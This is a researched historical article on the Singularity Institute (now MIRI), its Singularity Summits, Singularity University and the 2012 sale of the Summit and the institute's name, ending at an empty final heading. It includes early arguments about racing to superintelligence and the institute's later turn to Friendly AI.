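# The Singularity Institute, the Singularity Summit and Singularity University

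## Why was an AI institute named after the singularity?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the Singularity Summit and Singularity University all took their names from the technological singularity, a predicted turning point at which machines or enhanced humans exceed human intelligence, or at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute, a research nonprofit, in the United States in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. The institute ran the Summit, an annual conference, from 2006 to 2012. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and others founded Singularity University, a business-education organisation, in 2008.

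The institute is now known for its part in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its founders originally wanted to make the singularity happen soon.

### Two senses of the word

In mathematics a singularity can be a point where a function goes to infinity, and physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the term to the future creation of greater-than-human intelligence, most influentially in a 1993 essay. A novelist can extrapolate better rockets or faster computers, but cannot predict the thoughts of minds far cleverer than their own, so prediction fails once such minds exist.

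Kurzweil defined the singularity as "future accelerated technological change so rapid and profound" that it ruptures human history. The Foresight Institute quoted this definition in 2001 on a news page headed *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Kurzweil also expected intelligent machines, but as one product of a general acceleration that he inferred from trends such as the falling cost of computing.

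Yudkowsky, then aged 20, thought the second sense was replacing the first. In March 2000 *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, printed his letter complaining about this, reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He wrote that after Vinge coined the term, others tried to put a date on the event. One famous estimate compared Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, with the processing power of the brain and arrived at 2035. Others asked what would happen afterwards. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then AIs running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Including the first two years, the intervals add up to four years, so in theory speed becomes infinite on a definite date. This is a crude picture of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able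 to improve AI design produces successors, each faster or more capable than the last.

Yudkowsky argued that people then began to call any futurist's graph that rose to infinity a singularity. One such graph showed world population reaching infinity in 2029, which had nothing to do with intelligence. He wanted the word to refer again to the rise of greater-than-human minds and the resulting failure of prediction.

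### From an email list to an institute

Yudkowsky had found his audience among the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The Extropians argued about Vinge's idea on their email list, where the programmer Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson debated in September 1998 how quickly a singularity would unfold (Finney and Hanson, 1998). Finney imagined a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead at full speed while others hung back.

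In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a second, restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. Extropians had complained, he wrote, that their list neglected practical matters, that nobody on it had the resources to act, and that too many posts were poor. Members of the new list were to discuss projects, money and immediate choices, but not philosophy, ethics or whether a given future was desirable. He promised to relax his standards of dedication for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

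Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's launch to 11 March 1999, as does Yudkowsky's own charter for the list. The charter calls that day a Sunday, but it was a Thursday. His announcement, dated 5 April, sets the opening for 11 April, which was a Sunday, so "March" is almost certainly a mistake.

By September Yudkowsky was thinking about an organisation. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the Extropians who had founded their own institute and Foresight, how the two had incorporated, and where their first money had come from. On 1 January 2000 he published two long documents, one defining a movement and the other proposing an institute to serve it.

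The word "singularitarian" once meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) reserved it for someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) broadened it to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. By Kurzweil's definition, a singularitarian could do nothing to hasten the singularity, or even dread it.

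Four of Yudkowsky's principles define a singularitarian, and the other five only describe what most singularitarians think. The principle he called Singularity allows a wide range of expectations about the future. A person could expect an economic boom that ends hunger or expect the planet's mass to be turned into computers, and Yudkowsky accepted both because he thought people with either view should divide their efforts in much the same way. He even included people who defined the singularity as accelerating change, the usage he attacked in *Dr. Dobb's*.

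Activism is stricter because it requires acting to make a singularity more likely, not just thinking one possible or probable. Yudkowsky put it on a scale, with 25% for helping when an opportunity comes up, 50% for looking for opportunities and 80% for planning and creating them. He also counted the will to act in people who lacked the time or talent.

Under Ultratechnology, the singularity had to be a natural event that people caused with technology, such as AI or alterations to the brain. That ruled out magic, prophecy and destiny. A brilliant new philosophy didn't count as greater intelligence either, because it left the hardware of the mind unchanged. Religious motives were acceptable if kept out of the engineering, but a person whose real aim was Armageddon was supposed to use the name "Armageddonist".

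Globalism requires a singularitarian to share the fate of everyone else. It excludes a person who plans to be the first human uploaded into a computer and expects that first upload to leave the rest of humanity behind. A singularitarian does not have to be altruistic. Yudkowsky compared the case with libertarians, who may want liberty for all for purely selfish reasons. Even someone who expects the singularity to exterminate humanity can be a singularitarian, provided they expect to die too.

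None of the four principles required the outcome to be good for people. A descriptive principle, Apotheosis, expressed the hope of endless growth for every human being, but members could drop that hope.

### What the founders meant to build

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and published alongside the principles, explains the hurry. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, could kill everyone. He estimated that, at the current rate of research, nanotechnology had at least an even chance of arriving by 2010, while AI would arrive in about 2020. He concluded that someone had to speed up AI's arrival by a decade, and set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself until it surpasses one.

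Under the plan, programmers would first write a new language, Flare, and a general AI framework, Aicore, and release both as open-source code. The model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had come up with original ideas in game-playing and chip design. Companies would adopt Aicore because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and an industry would grow around it and improve it. Since the AI would specialise in source code, it would in time learn to improve its own. A final design would then run on rented supercomputers.

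A nonprofit was to coordinate this work. Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start with two programmers, and that $300,000 would keep the work going for three years. He wrote that with $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He expected most of the money to come from rich people in Silicon Valley. He ruled out venture capital because investors would want a profit, whereas "we're trying to bring about the end of the human condition".

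The passages on control read strangely beside the institute's later work. Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which the AI is nearly ready and the board of directors loses its nerve and demands "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that keep robots obedient and harmless in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He proposed leaving the decisions to the engineers and letting them walk out with the code if the board interfered. He also wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China if governments tried to regulate it. His plan treated demands for safeguards from outside the project mainly as a risk to the project.

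The institute was founded in Atlanta in July 2000. Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list. Timelines gives the date as 27 July and names Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, as the third founder. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article of the time, gives 22 July and omits her. Both sources are secondhand.

Within weeks Yudkowsky marked much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team could write the seed AI without an open-source movement or an AI industry, but the goal was the same. When Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked whether the institute meant to research the singularity or "exercise a belief system", he replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) quoted that answer in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* and added that the futurist John Smart was already handling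 the rest, such as spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences.

The full name puts the singularity first because it was the goal, and AI was the means the founders had picked. In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would have liked organisations to work on human intelligence enhancement as well, but that too few people wanted to pay for it: "Hence the Singularity Institute 'for Artificial Intelligence'." A reader preserved the remark in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

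### From speed to Friendly AI

Racing to build a superintelligence made sense to Yudkowsky because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs from memory the argument he held in 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and no action is better than another, so one may choose actions as though life has meaning. Humans have failed for millennia to find out what that meaning is, but he thought a superintelligence could. If it then wiped out humanity, either that would be right or nothing would be right or wrong.

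The cancelling step is valid arithmetic and would work equally well with 100 in place of zero, but the next step is a problem. Yudkowsky later thought he had pictured "should" as a force that would compel any mind able to work it out, and had assumed that whatever compelled such a mind was what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no reason to follow it.

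He gave up the assumption in two steps. The first came within a year of the founding, when he began to design for good behaviour before he believed it was necessary. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told supporters in April 2001 that the institute could now take tax-deductible donations. The longer notice on the Foresight Institute's page lists "Friendly AI" among its subjects, describes it as "goal architectures for benevolence", and mentions a plan to press the idea on other AI projects. It also gives the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as building the first transhuman AI.

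Friendly AI was the institute's term for an AI whose goals remain good for people as it improves itself. Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work whose first full version appeared on 15 June 2001. He started from the premise that a machine has no human nature. It would lack empathy, as well as arrogance and competitiveness, unless its programmers supplied them, as the summary in *Yudkowsky* explains. Designers therefore had to get the AI's goals right, but did not have to overcome an innate urge to rebel. He proposed making Friendliness the AI's single highest goal and everything else, including self-improvement, a means to it. The AI would treat its current description of that goal as an imperfect guess at what its programmers had meant, so it would take a correction as useful information rather than an attack on its aims.

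In the 19 April 2001 revision of the principles, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He now considered that "probably true", but said it was unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his attitude in 2001, when he saw Friendly AI as a precaution, something to do "just to be sure".

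The second step came from a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write. Its plot depended on a mindless physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to occur. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect gave him a third case. Each of the three, in his phrase, "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that did this an optimization process, a definition that does not include wisdom or conscience. An AI of this kind has a model of what its actions will lead to and a utility function, a rule that scores the results. With a different rule, the same machinery would pursue a different outcome with equal skill. He later concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

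MIRI dates the change of aim to 2000–2003, while Wikipedia gives 2005. Papers from the time support MIRI. Friendly AI was part of the institute's announced work by April 2001. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the collapse of the old assumption to "late 2002". Yudkowsky admits he is unsure of the years, and one reader remembered it as earlier, but the sequence fits because he places the insight after the online draft of a paper that, according to Timelines, he announced in April 2002. Nothing comparable happened in 2005. The institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006, and added the word "safe" only in 2007.

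The institute's public wording changed more slowly than its thinking. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced a page called "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and an introduction to Friendly AI. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), an April blog post, quotes a passage from the institute's website that defines the singularity in Vinge's sense and describes the institute as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A month later, the institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), had the gentler phrase "humane AI research" at its head. A newcomer in the spring of 2004 could easily have thought the institute wanted the singularity as fast as possible, although its main thinker had decided more than a year earlier that speed alone would be fatal.

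In March 2004 the institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director, its second full-time employee. Emerson had helped to organise the first Accelerating Change conference, a futurist meeting at Stanford University. Later that year Kurzweil, whose sense of the word "singularity" Yudkowsky had opposed, joined the advisory board. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to *Yudkowsky*, dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. The investor Peter Thiel joined them within a year. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, a short drive from Stanford.

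## What were the Singularity Summits, and what did they achieve?

The Singularity Summits began as a free one-day conference at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, fifteen months after the institute moved to California. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds and computers, hosted it. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) shared a press release that listed six co-sponsors: the institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a student transhumanist club and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics.

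At the time, the institute was careful not to claim the event as its own. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on a life-extension blog, called the institute the "principal driving force". Emerson replied that this was only partly accurate and that the Summit was a Stanford event. But he was the first press contact on the release, and he and Thiel moderated the day. The institute later claimed a larger role, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Most likely the institute did much of the work, and Stanford provided the hall and a respected name.

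Thiel's money probably reached the Summit by two routes. Clarium was a sponsor, though the release doesn't give the amount. Thiel had also just matched donations to the institute, up to $100,000, in a fundraiser that Timelines dates from December 2005 to February 2006. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article, part of this money was for organising the Summit, which is plausible but secondhand. Thiel joined the institute's advisory board six days before the fundraiser closed. Emerson attributed Thiel's interest to the institute's aims and especially to Yudkowsky's work.

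Thiel continued to support the institute. In *SIAI*, an outsider's examination of the institute's tax filings, Reinhart (2011) found that Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who gave at least $500,000.

### Kurzweil's part

Kurzweil gave the keynote, a year after *The Singularity Is Near* made him the best-known writer on the subject. The press release quoted him on accelerating change but defined the singularity as "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates", which combined the two senses Yudkowsky had tried to keep separate.

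Some readers were also confused about the institute's aims. In a comment on the Fight Aging! post, Kip Werking asked why people who thought the singularity would probably be a disaster were working to bring it on. He quoted the institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and suggested that the institute's purpose might be clearer if Werking replaced "singularity" with "Friendly AI".

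Kurzweil had been on the institute's advisory board since 2004. It is harder to establish whether he also joined the board of directors, which governs a nonprofit. The 2006 release introduces him only as keynote speaker and author. In *Can You Live Forever?*, the science journalist Carl Zimmer, who attended the 2009 Summit for *Playboy*, calls Kurzweil "director" of the institute. The copied Wikipedia article, from April 2011, lists him as one of several directors.

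That entry was probably out of date. A commenter who knew the institute's finances wrote under Reinhart's examination that the board had recently changed and now consisted of three major recent donors, Yudkowsky, and Michael Vassar, who had become the institute's president in 2009. Kurzweil was therefore probably a director by about 2009 and had left by some point in 2011. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* cannot confirm the dates because they include officers' names only from 2014, when his was not among them.

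### Seven conferences

The Summit came to last two days in most years, and from 2009 it alternated between California and New York. Organisers also held spin-off conferences in Melbourne from 2010 to 2012.

| Date | City | Attendance | Notable speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | No count; about 1,800 seats | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | About 600 | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro |
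| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Limited to 500 | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner, John Horgan |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | More than 800 | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Gary Marcus |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | No count | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | No count | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Michael Shermer |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | No count | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Melanie Mitchell |

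The figures for 2007 and 2009 come from journalists who covered the events, in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) and Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). The figures for 2006 and 2008 are capacities. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), an online event listing, gave the number of seats, and *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (Klein, 2008) announced the limit of 500.

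The institute claimed about 1,000 attendees a year in its *Strategic Plan* (2011), which dates from August of that year. Steunebrink (2012) circulated the same sentence two months after the last Summit, when inviting colleagues at a Swiss AI laboratory to a talk by institute staff that December. The figure cannot be a count of the 2011 or 2012 Summit, because the sentence was written before either took place. It may describe the 2010 Summit, which Reinhart understood to have been the largest up to then. Reinhart also reported that recordings had reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online.

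Admission to the Summits rose from nothing to $498 for a weekend ticket in the three years to 2009. Emerson (2007) advertised tickets at $50 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, although Reinhart believed the Summits were free until 2008.

### How much of the programme was about AI risk?

By 2006 the institute's main goal was to make sure that advanced AI would be beneficial. Comparing the first and last programmes roughly shows how far the Summits served that goal. The 2006 column below is based on the questions in the press release and the titles in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, and omits three people who only introduced or moderated. The 2012 column is based mainly on what each speaker was known for, so a few placements are debatable.

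| Subject | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 2: Bostrom, Yudkowsky | 3: Armstrong, Muehlhauser, Tallinn |
| Other AI | 4: Hofstadter, Kurzweil, More, Thrun | 5: Hanson, Kurzweil, Mitchell, Norvig, Vinge |
| Life extension and biology | 0 | 4: Avey, Deming, Wilbanks, Zimmer |
| Other | 5: Doctorow, Drexler, McKibben, Peterson, Smart | 8: Galef, Grandin, Kahneman, Koppel, Labenz, Olah, Pinker, Siddiqui |
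| Total | 11 | 20 |

Speakers on AI risk made up 18% of the total in 2006 and 15% in 2012. A broader count for 2006 would add Kurzweil, who was to ask how humans would stay in control, and the transhumanist Max More, who asked whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom", raising the share to 36%. A broader count for 2012 would add Hanson and Vinge, who had long argued about what superhuman minds would do, raising the share to only 25%. A stricter count for 2012 would drop Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, whose talk combined the intelligence explosion with multiple universes and the idea that ours is a simulation. On all of these counts, most of the programme was about other subjects. Yudkowsky did not speak in 2012.

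The Summit's other subjects changed over the years. At the first Summit, the other speakers mostly discussed the future of technology in general. K. Eric Drexler, for example, spoke on nanotechnology, and John Smart on theories of accelerating change. By 2012 the speakers included the famous psychologists Kahneman and Pinker, and Temple Grandin, an expert on animal behaviour. Timelines quotes Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, who later called the Summit "always off-topic" for the institute.

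The organisers also invited people who doubted the whole idea. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called his 2006 talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke from Maine, as a life-size 3D projection, on "Being good enough". In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be "a period, not an event", and Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned the evidence for accelerating growth, as Bailey reported. Horgan, a science journalist, spoke in 2008 and then wrote an essay called "Science Cult". The Summits were therefore not only for believers, although most of the sceptics responded to Kurzweil's forecasts rather than the institute's case that AI could be dangerous.

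### What the press made of them

Early coverage often conveyed the institute's concern. A *San Francisco Chronicle* preview of the 2006 Summit, excerpted on the Center for Genetics and Society's *Smarter than thou?* page, described a machine able to improve its own programming until nobody could predict its actions. It quoted Yudkowsky's warning that this could be "very, very bad if we get it wrong". The following year Bailey wrote in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, that the institute's chief goal was to make smarter-than-human AI friendly to humans. Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans* covered the same meeting and reported calls from AI researchers for ethical guidelines.

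Later reports dealt more with immortality and the people who hoped for it. Forbes covered the 2009 Summit under the headline "The Transhumanists" and called its speakers "tech soothsayers". The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* asked whether the futurists at the 2010 Summit were leading everyone towards a "nerdocalypse". Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* led with Vassar's prediction that people would either be killed by robots or live forever.

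Zimmer's account of the 2009 summit is the most substantial of these reports. He watched Kurzweil present graph after graph of exponentially improving technologies, to fierce applause. Kurzweil told the audience that thirty ordinary steps take you to 30, while thirty exponential steps, each doubling the last, take you to a billion. Zimmer objected that scientific understanding does not keep pace with technical power. Swine flu was spreading through New York during the talk. Researchers had sequenced the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, a number that was growing almost exponentially, yet New Yorkers could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. Kurzweil had also predicted in 1999 that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, but they had not.

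Zimmer quoted Horgan's description of the movement as "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science", but didn't fully endorse it. After the Summit he visited scientists working on brain implants and drugs that improve thinking. None took Kurzweil's vision seriously, but even their cautious forecasts unsettled Zimmer. Three years later he spoke at a Summit.

### Costs and income

The tax filings give only a partial account of the Summit's finances. Reinhart found $101,577 in Summit costs for 2007, spread over several parts of that year's return. By his reading, costs rose every year afterwards, and income from tickets and sponsors kept pace. All the income the institute reported from "program services" up to 2009 came from the Summit. ProPublica lists program service income of $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012, between 17% and 30% of the institute's total revenue. In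 2013, after the institute had sold the Summit, this income was $1,203. The Summit therefore probably brought in most of the program service income from 2010 to 2012, although the institute also spun off its courses in rational thinking at about the time of the sale.

The Summit made little profit at first. In February 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". That October's Summit raised much more money. In *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), the institute announced that it had raised more than $300,000, a third each from Tallinn, other donors and tickets. The institute's annual payroll was then about $350,000.

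Those figures do not quite match the tax return. A third of $300,000 is about $100,000 in ticket sales, but programme income for the year was $282,134. Sponsorship or course fees could explain the difference, or the institute may have subtracted its costs before announcing the total. The profit on the 2011 Summit is therefore uncertain, but two-thirds of the announced money was gifts, so the conference was more valuable to the institute as a place to meet donors than as a business.

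### What came of the Summits

The institute also hoped the Summits would draw able people into its work. Its 2011 plan listed three speakers who had "gone on to produce important work" on its mission: Chalmers, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller. Their work came after the talks, but there is good evidence that the Summit was a cause only in Chalmers's case.

Chalmers, a leading philosopher of consciousness, spoke in 2009 about uploading a human mind to a computer. He asked whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Zimmer reports that Chalmers saw no difference in principle between neurons and silicon, and thought the best way to preserve identity was to replace the brain neuron by neuron while the person stayed awake. Chalmers's 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" argues that once people can build an AI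 more intelligent than themselves, an intelligence explosion should follow unless something prevents it. It then discusses how to constrain such systems, and after that, uploading.

In the paper's acknowledgements, Chalmers writes that the invitation to the 2009 Summit spurred him to think further about these questions, which had interested him since he was a student. This is strong evidence because it is the author's own account, written at the time. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) says that his two papers on the singularity introduced the topic to mainstream philosophers, and credits Vassar, who ran the institute during those years, with building the relationship.

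The Summit also helped DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, get funding. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in August 2010, the year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has told interviewers that they wanted to reach Thiel, whom they thought bold enough to fund them. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about chess, which Thiel had played seriously, instead of pitching the company. He suggested that the game works so well because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited the founders back the next day to pitch and became one of their first major investors.

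Hassabis was there, so his account is good evidence that the Summit brought DeepMind's founders and Thiel together. We can only guess whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere. The result was also odd for the institute, because its conference had helped finance a company that set out to build the kind of AI the institute thought most dangerous.

There is much less evidence that the Summit led to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies. Tegmark, a physicist, led its founding in 2014, and Tallinn was one of four co-founders who joined him. Both men spoke at the 2011 Summit. MIRI's newsletter lists Tegmark among the academics with whom Vassar had built relationships, but it doesn't say that their relationship began through the Summit. Tallinn was interested before the 2011 Summit, since he was already matching donations to the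 Singularity Institute in December 2010. The Summit may have strengthened these ties, but the fact that two of the founders spoke there three years earlier is weak evidence that it created the new institute.

The Summit's connection to later conferences is better documented. Amy Willey Labenz produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012 and later organised EA Global in some years. EA Global is the main conference of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Timelines reports that EA Global inherited some of the Summit's characteristics.

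Prominent speakers did not necessarily make the institute more credible. In the 2011 conversation, GiveWell's side observed that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with the institute through events such as the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

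## What is Singularity University, and why did it buy the institute's name?

Singularity University is a company in Santa Clara, California, that sells short courses on new technology, mainly to business executives. It began as a nonprofit in September 2008, a month before the third Singularity Summit. Four years later it bought the Summit and the name "Singularity Institute".

### A founding at NASA

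On 20 September 2008, Pete Worden, director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, hosted a "Founders Conference" for the new school. The school's founders included Kurzweil, X Prize Foundation chair Diamandis, and Robert Richards and Michael Simpson of the International Space University. They modeled the school on that university, an interdisciplinary school for the study of space that started at MIT in 1987. A group of "associate founders" contributed money, time and contacts.

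The school launched publicly on 3 February 2009, the day Kurzweil and Diamandis were due to present their plans at the TED conference in Long Beach. Its press release, which SpaceRef published as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), opened by citing the support of NASA and Google. NASA announced the same day that it was leasing space at Ames to the school. Both releases listed Worden among the founders.

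NASA (2009) later clarified that Worden had hosted the meeting and that he and other Ames staff had advised the founders, but that no NASA employee had any other part in running the school or any financial interest in it. Employees could still lecture there or enrol as students. NASA was therefore the school's landlord and an early adviser, a much smaller role than the launch had implied.

### What it taught

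The main course was a summer programme for graduate-level students. The founders announced a nine-week programme, which soon grew to ten. For the rest of the year they planned three-day courses for chief executives and ten-day courses for managers. The summer students covered ten fields, from biotechnology and energy to finance, and worked on ways to use technology against large problems such as disease and poverty. One group founded Matternet in 2011 to deliver goods by drone in developing countries without good roads. In 2016 a Dutch student won a place with a design for a bottle that gets clean water and energy from urine.

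The teaching focused on "exponential technologies", the school's term for technologies whose performance or cost supposedly improves by a steady proportion each year. Performance that improves by 41% a year doubles about every two years and grows about 30-fold in ten. Diamandis promised to show executives how such technologies might transform their companies over the next five to ten years.

Companies paid for much of this. Google was the first "corporate founder", and Autodesk, Nokia, Genentech and others followed. Google's grant was $1.5 million a year before it ended.

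The school could call itself a university without accreditation because no US federal law reserves the word for accredited institutions. McDonald's also uses the word, for Hamburger University, where it has trained restaurant managers since 1961. Accreditation is voluntary and matters mostly to schools that want other institutions to recognise their degrees or want their students to receive federal aid, and Singularity University offered no degrees.

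### How it differed from the institute

AI risk had no clear place in the curriculum. AI shared one of the ten original fields with robotics and cognitive computing, and another field covered policy, law and ethics, so lecturers could discuss dangers. But at the launch Kurzweil presented AI as one of the few technologies powerful enough to solve humanity's major problems. In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) listed eight subjects, which included design for the first time and omitted forecasting, space, and policy, law and ethics.

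The two organisations also had different aims. In 2009 the school wanted to train leaders who would "facilitate the development" of exponential technologies. The institute thought that faster progress in AI could be disastrous if nobody had worked out how to make it safe. A MIRI newsletter printed the abstract of a talk that Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, was to give at Stanford in February 2013. In the abstract, he wrote that he expected superhuman AI to harm humanity by default, and so wanted safety research to outpace research on making AI more capable.

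In *The Singularity Wars* (2013), Joshua Fox argued that the institute and the university had almost nothing in common except the word "singularity". He thought the university had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense. Kurzweil wrote about a transformation of human life around the 2040s, but the school mostly taught the next generation of gadgets and techniques, an outlook Yudkowsky called "technoyay". A commenter objected that Kurzweil's singularity results from accelerating change, and that the school helps people contribute to that change or at least profit from it. Fox replied that the school dealt with the present, relatively slow stage of the acceleration, but accepted that the word now covered such work. The five-to-ten-year horizon that Diamandis offered executives supports Fox's description.

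Even Kurzweil linked the organisations less closely than he appeared to. Another commenter, who had looked at the institute's board minutes, wrote that for most of his time as a director, Kurzweil had not known he was one, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson.

### From nonprofit to company

In 2012 Singularity University began converting into a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The new company, Singularity Education Group, incorporated in 2013 and took "Singularity University" as its trade name. In 2018 it announced a $32 million investment, with Boeing among the lead investors.

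*Bloomberg Businessweek* published a critical investigation in February of that year. Teachers told the magazine they were frustrated by the company's focus on profit. The magazine also reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, that an executive had aided a theft, and that the organisation had discriminated.

In 2019 the company left Ames for Santa Clara, bought the technology news site Futurism, and added franchise partners in Brazil and Australia. It sold Futurism two years later.

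The company's worst publicity came from Abundance360, a members' programme that Diamandis had founded in 2013 for people interested in exponential technologies and longer life. In February 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the group had held a "mostly maskless" event in Santa Monica, in breach of a local stay-at-home order, and that COVID-19 had spread among attendees. The magazine reported in a second article that Diamandis had then tried to sell them treatments that a Stanford professor called "quackery". Diamandis publicly admitted he had been wrong to think he could keep a small group safe in a bubble.

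Singularity Education Group still trades as Singularity University, and Aaron Vaccaro has been its president since 2023. It offers executive courses, consulting and support for start-ups, and Abundance360 is now one of its programmes.

### The sale of December 2012

Singularity University approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, and they closed the deal a year later. On 6 December 2012 the two organizations announced that the university was acquiring the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would carry on under a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years.

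Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, said the Summit would enrich its teaching and expand its network. The university planned a larger conference organized around its own eight subjects. Nail did not explain why the university also wanted the institute's name, but the timing suggests that it wanted to strengthen its brand. The university was becoming a business whose main asset was its brand, and three weeks earlier it had announced the purchase of Singularity Hub, a science and technology news site. With the Summit, the institute's name and the web address, it would own most of the well-known uses of "singularity". MIRI similarly described the Summit as a key asset for the university "in the singularity brand space".

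Fox saw the sale as an example of the Coase theorem, the economic principle that if two parties can bargain easily over a right, it should end up with whichever values it more, whoever owned it first. The name was more useful to Singularity University, which could sell courses under it, than to the institute, which had to keep explaining that it was not Singularity University.

The institute had not owned the web address for long, either. According to Timelines, singularity.org began redirecting to the institute's pages in July 2011, and the institute made it the address of its main website in June 2012. By August 2013, Singularity University was running singularity.org.

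### How much did it pay?

Neither side announced a price, but the institute's tax filings give some idea of it. ProPublica lists $332,324 from "sales of assets" in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, with nothing in 2010 or 2011. The entries do not identify the assets or the buyer. The figures are gains after costs rather than sale prices, but the institute had little purchase cost to subtract because it had built the Summit and its brand itself.

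The 2012 figure is very likely a payment from Singularity University, since the institute had no other known asset of that value to sell. The 2013 figure is less certain, because it could be a second instalment or could include donated shares or cryptocurrency that MIRI sold. The price was about $330,000 if only the 2012 figure came from the deal, and about $700,000 if both did.

Even the lower amount mattered to the institute, which finished 2012 with a surplus of $319,847 but would have lost about $12,000 without the asset sale. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than towards ordinary expenses. The same newsletter asked for donations, so the institute had to explain why it still needed money for its daily work.

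### The Summit under its new owner

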